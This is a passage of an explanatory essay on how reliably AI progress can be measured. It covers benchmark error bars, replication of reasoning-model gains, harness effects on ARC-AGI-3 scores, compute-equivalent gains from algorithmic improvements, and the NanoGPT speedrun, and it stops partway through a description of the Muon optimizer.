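The standard error of a score of 80% on 500 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A model whose true success rate is 80% would usually score between about 76.5% and 83.5% on such a test. If two models at this level are tested on separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.5 points, so a two-point gain could easily be noise.

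When both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question gives a better test of the gain than comparing their total scores. A two-point gain on 500 questions means ten more correct answers. Suppose the new model solves 30 questions that the old one missed, and misses 20 that the old one solved. The standard error of the difference is about √(30 + 20), or 7 questions, so the gain is still unconvincing. If the new model instead solves 12 that the old one missed and misses only 2 that the old one solved, the standard error is under 4 questions, and the gain is probably real. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the results for each question to tell them apart.

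Scores on small tests are much less precise. A score of 30% on 30 questions has a standard error of more than 8 points. AIME, the school mathematics contest that DeepSeek used to track R1's training, has 30 questions a year, each worth 3.3 points. The 62-point rise during R1-Zero's training is far too large to be chance. The finished R1 beat R1-Zero by 1.9 points on the same test, which is less than one question.

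Language models add a second kind of noise because their output is partly random, so the same question can get a different answer on each run. Averaging many runs reduces this noise, but the average still depends on which 30 questions are in the test.

### Do reasoning gains hold up when someone else measures them?

After DeepSeek released R1, many groups applied further reinforcement learning to small open models and reported large gains in mathematics. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) first measured how much such scores vary when the model stays the same. They took nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and ran each 20 times on three mathematics tests. On AIME 2024, one model's score could vary by up to 15 points between runs.

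Seemingly minor evaluation choices also affected scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, moved average scores by up to 15 points. Running one model on different computer clusters moved its AIME score by up to 8 points. Another model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with a second, though scores from the two programs usually differed by only a point or two. Models also scored lower when the program cut off their answers early or left out the prompt format they expected.

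The team then retested the published models under standard conditions, using settings suited to each model and running each one ten times on the AIME tests, including the newer AIME 2025 questions. The table gives some of the averages. The first five rows show a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs and four models built from it. The last three show a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba and two models built from it.

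| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Starting point | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | Further RL | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| STILL-3 | Further RL | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | Further RL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | Further RL | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Starting point | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| LIMR | RL | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero 7B | RL | 28.0% | 8.8% |

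Almost nothing remained of the 10 to 15% gains reported for the Open-RS models on several tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that, of the models built on R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR made robust gains across the tests. RL did more for models that hadn't already been trained on R1's outputs. It significantly improved the Qwen models on several larger tests, though usually by no more than Alibaba's own post-training had.

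The paper's criticism of the first group may be a little too harsh. One chart compares each model's average with the spread of R1-Distill's individual runs, but an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. R1-Distill's runs had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the standard error of its average is 4.8 ÷ √10, or about 1.5 points. STILL-3's six-point gain on AIME 2024 is therefore larger than run-to-run noise would explain. But the gain shrinks to under two points on the 2025 questions, so the stronger objection is that it doesn't carry over to a new test.

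Training on worked examples did better than RL. OpenThinker2, a 7-billion-parameter model from this group, rose from 12.3% to 53.0% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 41.0% on AIME 2025. The team takes such results as evidence that this kind of training is more mature than RL. But the comparison isn't equal, because the worked examples came from larger and stronger models. It also covers only small models and the RL recipes of early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what a large developer can now do with RL.

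### Leaked questions, faulty questions and longer answers

LIMR gained ten points on the 2024 questions and nothing on the 2025 ones, which illustrates a problem that more runs can't fix. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, for instance because people discussed them online. The model may then recall an answer without being able to solve similar problems. A milder version of this problem occurs when developers keep whichever training recipe scores best on a familiar test. Even if they never train on its questions, they still select for whatever suits that test.

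The usual check for contamination is a new test of the same kind, written after the model was trained. A lower score on the new test doesn't prove contamination, because its questions may be harder, as Hochlehnert and colleagues think the AIME 2025 questions are. It is more informative to check whether the improved model keeps its lead over the model it was tuned from. Even this comparison is imperfect for LIMR, because a model that solves under a tenth of the questions has few chances to show a gain.

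The same problem appeared in older studies. The NAS design came from a search that judged candidates by their scores on Penn Treebank. After equal tuning, NAS was within 1.4 points of the LSTM on that text but almost 4 points behind on another collection.

Some test questions are graded incorrectly because the answer key contains an error or the grading software rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form. If a test marks every correct answer wrong on 5% of its questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 98% must have matched some of the wrong answers in the key, which suggests that it has seen the key. These faults matter most near the top of the scale, where more of the remaining errors may come from the test than from the model.

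Developers can also raise a score by using more computation on each question. R1-Zero's AIME score rose by almost nine points when it answered each question repeatedly and submitted its most common answer. Buyers may value the better answers, but a fair comparison has to give the old model the same amount of computation or report the amount used next to the score.

Published scores can also change after a launch. OpenAI altered five figures in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, according to archived copies described in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which relays a Fortune investigation. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. A rival's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry a few points of noise. Two Stanford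 researchers use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. Whether noise or repeated testing explains the changes, a difference of a few points in a launch table deserves little weight.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest recent example of how much the conditions matter. In this puzzle-game benchmark, players have to discover each game's rules and goal. The organiser, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline, so it has to finish levels efficiently.

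On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for the model on games that the foundation keeps private. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. The model's parameters were the same both times.

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old history, used compaction, in which the system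 summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. The Provider Adapter offers Astra the same two features.

Extra spending doesn't explain the higher score, since the 99.9% run cost about $18,800 and the 62.7% run about $26,100. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. With the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off and only 17.5% on the "low" reasoning setting. It is odd that the score was higher with reasoning off, and this is a reason not to give much weight to small differences between the runs.

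OpenAI argues that the model deserves credit for the higher score because OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and its products let them do so. On this view, a harness that deletes the reasoning tests the model under a handicap nobody would impose in practice. The two features are also general ones that any developer can use, and they contain no hints about the games.

TNW takes the opposite view, arguing that the 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. Much of the launch coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored with the standard harness, and so credited the model with the harness's effect. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If a harness can do that for another model, a near-perfect score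 isn't by itself evidence of a better model.

ARC Prize keeps both results because they measure different things. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same minimal conditions, and the foundation thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it.

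One can roughly separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Changing the model from Sol to Astra added about 55 points with the standard harness and about 60 with the added memory features, although the second figure compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Astra's 99.9% on the private ones. Changing the harness added about 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Both effects are large, but the model's is larger. TNW is therefore right that comparing 99.9% with 7.8% was unfair, but the fair comparison still shows a very big improvement. ARC Prize describes Astra as "a noticeable step-function change" but declines to call it AGI.

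Even a gain this large may not appear on other tests. Astra scored 61, the same as Sol, on the version of the Intelligence Index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis was using at the launch. Astra made fewer false statements on a test of knowledge but did worse on several other tests. A day later, the firm replaced that version of the index with one that has harder tasks and more private questions.

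A near-perfect score also leaves little room to measure the next version. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider's harness, which is no real gain over 99.9%, though its run cost less than a quarter as much. The standard harness makes the test harder, and there the model still showed an improvement in ability, beating its predecessor by 7.6 points.

### Checking a new claim

Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 by 13.6 points on the software engineering test FrontierSWE v2 is typical of reported gains. There are five things to check, in this order.

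1. **Equal tuning.** Anyone who credits a new training method with the gain has to show that the old method, with as much tuning, would have done worse. Outsiders can't test this for a closed model.
2. **Equal compute.** A longer training run could produce the same gain without a better method. The two versions should also have the same budget when they answer, or the cost of each should stand beside its score.
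3. **The same harness.** Both versions need the same tools, memory and number of attempts. If a new harness came with the new model, testing each model with each harness separates the two effects.
4. **Unseen tasks.** The lead should hold on problems that someone wrote after both versions had finished training, or that the testers have kept private.
5. **Error bars.** If the test had 100 tasks, the 13.6-point gain would be about two standard errors, which is borderline. With 500 tasks it would be more than four, and chance would be a poor explanation.

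The first check and the training half of the second matter when someone claims a method is new. A customer who only wants to know whether Fable 5.2 writes better software can skip them and start with the cost of each answer.

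## Has past progress come from a few large ideas or many small ones?

A fair comparison can show that one change helped, but judging whether a field advanced through a few large changes or hundreds of small ones also requires comparing their sizes. Test scores are a poor measure of size because equal gains can differ in difficulty. Going from 95% to 100% is a much bigger achievement than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. Researchers therefore usually measure how much compute a change saves. Compute is the amount of calculation in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

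### Compute-equivalent gain

The *compute-equivalent gain* expresses this saving as a factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, let this factor vary with the size of the training run. If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same performance with

C ÷ f(C)

where f(C) is the gain at that size. Suppose the old method needs 10^18 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^17. Then f(10^18) is 4.

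If the efficiency gain f is always 4, the new method saves three quarters of the compute for a student and a large company alike. But f might grow with training compute, C. If f doubles whenever C rises tenfold, the gain is 4 at 10^18 FLOP, 8 at 10^19 and 64 at 10^22. This is a *scale-dependent improvement*. The same idea looks like a useful tweak when tested on a small model and a breakthrough when used to train a large one.

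Gains from separate methods should multiply if the methods don't interfere with each other, so researchers usually compare them by their logarithms. If one change brings a tenfold gain and another a 1,000-fold gain, the total gain is 10,000-fold, and the first change contributes 25% of the log gain and the second 75%.

### A 44-fold gain in image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate of this kind at OpenAI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's first five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet's test images. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks, mostly from public code with its suggested settings, and measured how much compute each one needed to match that accuracy.

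| Network | Efficiency relative to AlexNet | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | |
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 2.6 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 1.9 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 1.8 |

By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same performance. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, which is equivalent to multiplying by about 1.68 each year, the rate Amodei has cited.

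No single step in the table accounts for most of the gain. The largest, GoogLeNet, accounts for about 39%, measured on a log scale. Hernandez and Brown credit five ideas: sparser connections, batch normalisation (which keeps the numbers passing between layers in a steady range), residual connections (shortcuts around layers), automated search for architectures, and choosing a network of the right size for the task. They ran only a few experiments to separate these ideas, so they couldn't determine how much each one contributed.

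The 44-fold figure also depends on some minor choices. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps often raised the measured efficiency of the later networks by a factor of two to four, although it hardly changed their final accuracy. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold.

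The accuracy target matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied the same definition to several targets and found that the compute needed to get 60% of images right on the first guess halved every 7.7 months. For a target of 88%, close to the accuracy of the best models at the time, it halved every 0.67 months.

A measure that starts from AlexNet also leaves out the gain from AlexNet itself. Hernandez and Brown suspect that the ideas that first make an ability possible save far more compute than later refinements do. Nobody ran the older methods at the enormous scale they would have needed, so this saving doesn't appear in the data. The table may therefore make small steps look more important than they were, because it starts after a large one.

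### A 22,000-fold gain in language models

For language, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used statistics instead of retraining old models. They collected published and new results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula to them:

loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

Effective parameters are the actual number of parameters multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication, and effective data works the same way. A 2020 model can therefore have a lower loss than a 2015 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text. In the formula, this difference represents better methods.

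Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If this trend is extended from 2014 to 2023, the improvement in methods is equivalent to as much as 22,000 times more compute. (Gundlach and colleagues give the same figure for 2012 to 2023, the years the data cover.) Over the same period, developers increased actual compute about a million-fold, so by this account compute contributed more than methods did.

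Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain directly, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, and they warn that recent methods may do little for very small models. They also estimated the gain from the transformer at 7.2 times, with a wide interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the total log gain, so most of the total would have come from other, presumably smaller, changes. Progress also didn't clearly slow after the transformer arrived, though one might expect a slowdown if that one idea had produced most of the gain.

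Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to the assumption that every developer has equally good methods in a given year. Some have better methods than others, and developers decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes part of the methods' effect to the data and understates progress in methods. If good methods lead developers to use less data, the formula overstates that progress. In Whitfill's simulation, the formula estimated true progress of 45% a year as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

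Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues overestimate the rate of progress. Their fit puts β, which determines how quickly more data lowers the loss, at about 0.04, while controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. Calculating the rate involves dividing by β, so the estimate could be nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two figures could differ for other reasons. The full correction is hard to believe. If the whole growth rate were nine times lower, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold, yet Hernandez and Brown found that the transformer alone matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute. Still, the objection shows that a trend fitted to published models can be badly wrong in either direction.

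### What the small changes add up to

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, in which they removed a component or replaced it with an older one. After each change, they retuned the learning rate and measured how much compute the model needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

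| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block of a layer | Normalising after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to normalise | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Inverse square-root schedule | Under 1.05 |

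The team built a "Retro" transformer with older versions of four components: the activation function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. The updates to these components are small ideas. If their separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole path from an LSTM, the standard text network before the transformer, to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

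A likely explanation is that an old component works worse in a modern network than it did in an old one, because the parts around it no longer suit it. Each ablation would then overstate progress by including some of this mismatch. The exact shortfall depends on the method, since the 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. The product is too high either way, but for the four refinements the gap is modest when measured on individual runs (3.55 against 2.7). A long series of 1.2-fold improvements will still probably compound to somewhat less than their full product.

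Even with generous allowances for changes the team didn't test, the total gain at this scale is small. Published estimates suggest gains of about 2 times from mixture of experts, 3 times from better datasets and 1.6 times from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, and 22,000 is nearly 300 times larger.

### Why the transformer gains more at scale

To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and the transformers 1.6 to 29 million. All of them learned from the same collection of web text, and the team tuned the learning rate in the same way for each design. They then fitted a curve to the best results at each amount of compute:

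loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the estimated loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer.

These numbers look similar, but the difference between them compounds. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute-equivalent gain gives

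f(C) = constant × C^(1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093)

The exponent is about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9. On the fitted curves, the advantage is 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. At the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the advantage is about 77.

If the two values of α were equal, C would drop out of the formula and the gain would be constant. The Retro transformer's α of 0.089 is close to the modern version's, so the modern version's advantage grows by only about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat the later refinements as scale-invariant. They also found little difference in α between the optimizers AdamW and SGD.

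Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change that matters more at scale, in how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on more parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. The two recommendations are nearly the same for small models but differ more for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues used formulas from the two papers to calculate the gain from switching to the second recommendation, and didn't train models to test it.

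Finally they extended all this to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller refinements | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the log gain that the study reconstructs. The reconstructed gain falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. If small ideas produced all of that missing factor, the two large changes would account for a little over 70% of the total log gain.

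This may also explain why Ho and colleagues gave the transformer only a fifth of the credit. (Their estimate was 7.2-fold, not the 60-fold that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to them.) In their formula, the transformer's benefit hardly changes with scale. If its real advantage grew as developers spent more each year, the formula would have attributed most of that growth to the passing of time, making it look like a steady flow of new ideas.

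### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest LSTM in the study used roughly 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 figures therefore depend on the curves staying straight over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute, and nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale.

Small errors in α grow when the curve is extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. When they held the curve to its measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, partly because that range includes curves that no longer fit the small runs. The two large changes contributed most of the gain throughout both ranges, so that conclusion depends less on the exact exponents than the estimate of 3,360 does.

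The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. The team used a recipe close to that of Melis and colleagues, whose retuned LSTM had beaten its newer rivals, but removed a setting that hurt performance on web text. They also checked that one layer worked better than two. Still, they acknowledge that hyperparameters they didn't find could narrow the gap or even change the exponent.

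It's also debatable whether the transformer counts as one idea. It combines attention, which lets each word draw on any earlier one, with residual connections and layer normalisation, which researchers had developed for other networks. The experiment compares the whole package with an LSTM, so it doesn't show which part produces the steeper curve. The evidence supports a few large transitions better than a few large inventions, because a transition may combine several inventions, none of which would have done much alone.

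If the result does hold at large scale, the size of an improvement on a small model is poor evidence of whether a method is a minor refinement or a major advance. A scale-dependent method looks modest in a cheap experiment. It may even do worse than the old method there and overtake it only in a run that few laboratories can afford.

### Progress compared with what?

Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on which old method one compares against. Imagine a developer that uses one unchanged method, a transformer with mixture of experts, for three years, and quadruples its compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage of mixture of experts over an ordinary "dense" transformer at a constant factor of 2. They calculate that the same series of models would pull away from LSTMs by about 63% a year. If the first model is 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, the results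 are:

| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 3 | 2,657 | 2 |

In this example, progress is rapid and exponential when measured against the LSTM, but there is none when measured against the dense transformer. Both measurements are correct. Nobody has invented anything since the first year, and the developer has only made more use of an old invention by spending more.

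The conventional way to estimate progress hides this. It assumes that capability equals algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute, and it counts as better algorithms whatever compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until compute grows too. According to the paper, Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the conventional model is wrong. That claim is too strong for experiments on models of this size, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the formula implies that progress in methods would slow down whenever growth in compute did, however many researchers were at work.

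### What the study leaves out

The study compares architectures, optimizers and ways of allocating compute. It leaves out data and post-training, and covers innovations only through 2023. Some of the changes it tests also have benefits that it doesn't count. RMSNorm, for example, makes training more stable, which may allow a larger run to finish.

Data may be the most important omission for pretraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each stage from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections run from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and was filtered for quality by software. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on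 ten fairly easy benchmarks. By the end of the period, better data improved results as much as 12 times the compute would have, and better model recipes as much as 3.7 times the compute.

This evidence leans towards gradual work. Filtering web pages better didn't require a new kind of network, and Patel and Han relay the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that one can find many such improvements by trying them out. But the result is limited because the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary web English, which favours text of that kind. A collection called the Pile, which adds patents, computer code and scientific papers, did worse on them than the older OpenWebText. Careful filtering also helps small models most, while a large model needs so much text that strict filtering may leave too little. Patel and Han also think better model recipes were valuable mainly because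 they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure.

Patel and Han describe data and recipes as mostly independent, so their separate gains of 12 and 3.7 times would multiply to about 44 times. But the joint gain they measured was 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. The benchmark scores are noisy, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is in the same direction as the one Gundlach and colleagues found.

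Post-training is harder to measure because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the move from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That would be larger than the gain from any single refinement in the ablations, but well below the extrapolated gain from the transformer. The estimate leaves out the extra computation that a reasoning model needs for each answer.

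### Why current estimates disagree

Recent estimates of the yearly gain differ several times over, and most have wide margins of error.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the benefit of extra compute alone, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since each generation used one recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. But one Llama generation alone implies a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The method also assumes that gains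 don't depend on scale, because there weren't enough data to test whether they do.

*The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. Its best guess is 10 times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The author, who also worked on the 22,000-fold estimate, calls the evidence shoddy and accepts that Whitfill's objection could be devastating.

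| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Model design and use of compute, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Data and model recipes in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks, mostly pretraining | 6 |
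| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 |

Much of the disagreement is about what to include. The two lowest estimates for language models come from controlled experiments, which count only the changes they tested. The higher estimates are residuals, so they include everything that recorded compute doesn't explain, such as better data, some post-training, and distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance using about 3% of the larger model's training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

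The answer also depends on how progress is measured. Developers now choose training data to suit the tasks in benchmarks, so benchmark scores can rise faster than general skill at predicting text. A gain measured at 10^19 FLOP of training compute may be larger or smaller at the scale of a commercial model.

Even estimates that agree may do so by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates of a 3- or 4-fold improvement a year: the 2024 figure from Ho and colleagues, Amodei's guess, and the figure in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The first two are about the cost of training a model, while the third is about the cost of running one, which can fall for different reasons.

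Epoch AI guesses that models become ten times as efficient each year, but doubts that changes in design alone could explain such a rate. It would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, although both are transformers with fairly similar designs. The gains might instead come from a few old ideas that help more at larger scale, or from better data. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* relays an essay in which Beren Millidge argues for data. Epoch AI thinks both play a part, but notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. A few scale-dependent ideas can't easily explain that improvement, because their gains grow only when compute does. Better data can explain it, as can extra post-training, which most of these estimates barely measure.

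## Can many small adjustments add up to a large advance?

Most estimates of what small changes add up to are reconstructed after the fact. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model quickly, is a more direct test because it logs every improvement in order. Contestants must train a 124-million-parameter network to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 processors. They can change nearly everything else, including the architecture, the optimizer, the hyperparameters and the low-level code.

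### From 45 minutes to 86 seconds

In an April 2026 note, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors since May 2024. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43, so training became about 31 times as fast. The first "record" is just the 45-minute starting point, according to a copy of the project's history on Ecosyste.ms, which leaves 76 improvements. Their average size is

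(45 ÷ 1.43)^(1/76) ≈ 1.046

or roughly 4.5% each. If 76 gains of that size merely added up, training would be about 4.5 times as fast. They reach 31 because each one speeds up a run that the earlier ones had already made faster.

The average combines large early gains with much smaller later ones. In a second study, published in July, METR (2026) followed the competition to record 82, by which point the total speedup was 33-fold. Training time had fallen by 57% since record 19, and no single change in that stretch contributed more than 8%. These figures imply that the first 18 improvements made training about 14 times as fast, at an average of 16% each, while the next 63 made it 2.3 times as fast, at about 1.3% each.

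Larry Dial, a leading contestant, lists some of the later changes in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025). By his rough estimates, sixteen changes saved between half a second and four seconds each, for a total of 28 seconds. Ten altered the model or its training, including one that only removed part of the first layer, and six made the code run faster.

Everyone in the competition trains to the same loss, so the model that takes 86 seconds to train is about as good as the one that took 45 minutes. The 31-fold gain is therefore in training speed, although a developer could use the time saved to train a better model.

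### How much came from small ideas?

METR's April note sorts the records by how obvious the idea was. The examples are real records.

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Adjusting a setting or using a ready-made library | Halving the cap on the model's raw token scores, from 30 to 15 (record 18) |
| Moderate | Adapting a method in a way that takes expertise | Raising the batch size in three phases (record 46) |
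| Deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious borrowing from another field | Giving every layer extra information about pairs of tokens (record 62) |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer (record 3) |

Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times as fast, out of a total speedup of 31-fold. Speedups multiply, so the deeper ideas contributed a factor of 31 ÷ 21, or about 1.5. On a log scale, the shallow and moderate changes account for almost 90% of the gain. Among the deeper ideas, Muon alone made training about 1.35 times as fast, so the others together added a further speedup of only about 10%.

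The note also sorts the records by where the idea came from.

| Origin | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | FlashAttention 3, a fast library for the attention calculation (record 29) | 6.7 |
| Adapted from existing work | Shortcuts between early and late layers, a pattern from the U-net design (record 11) | 3.0 |
| Invented in the speedrun | Paired Head Attention, a new form of attention (record 58) | 1.6 |

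Most of the first 20 records updated an old recipe with published research, while a third of the later ones were inventions. This helps explain why the speedrun looks so fast. Its 31-fold improvement in 22 months is more than sixfold a year, whereas two estimates that METR cites put the improvement in compute efficiency since the original GPT-2 of 2019 at 1.6 to 1.7 times a year. The speedrun also counts faster code, which those estimates leave out, but a good part of the difference must be catching up with published research.

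One METR researcher classified the changes by reading the code and description of each, with help from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Someone else might classify them differently, and the labels apply only to the contestant's own step. Record 12 cut a lot of time by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming attention. The switch took little ingenuity, but the tool is sophisticated. A long series of steps that each take little ingenuity can therefore depend on sophisticated work that other people did first.

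The labels also don't reflect effort. The contestant behind record 46 told METR that he had spent about 40 hours on it, much of that reading nearly every relevant paper. The result was a fairly small patch that saved 2%. Record 43 was a one-line change that took five hours and saved 1.3%.

### How tuning produced a new optimizer

Muon is the best example of a new method to come out of the speedrun. Keller Jordan, who created the speedrun, and several collaborators developed Muon in 2024 to replace AdamW for most of the network.

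For each layer, training produces a matrix of proposed changes to the parameters. The matrix combines many independent directions of change, and a few of them are usually much stronger than the rest. Linear algebra can separate the directions from their strengths:

G = U S Vᵀ

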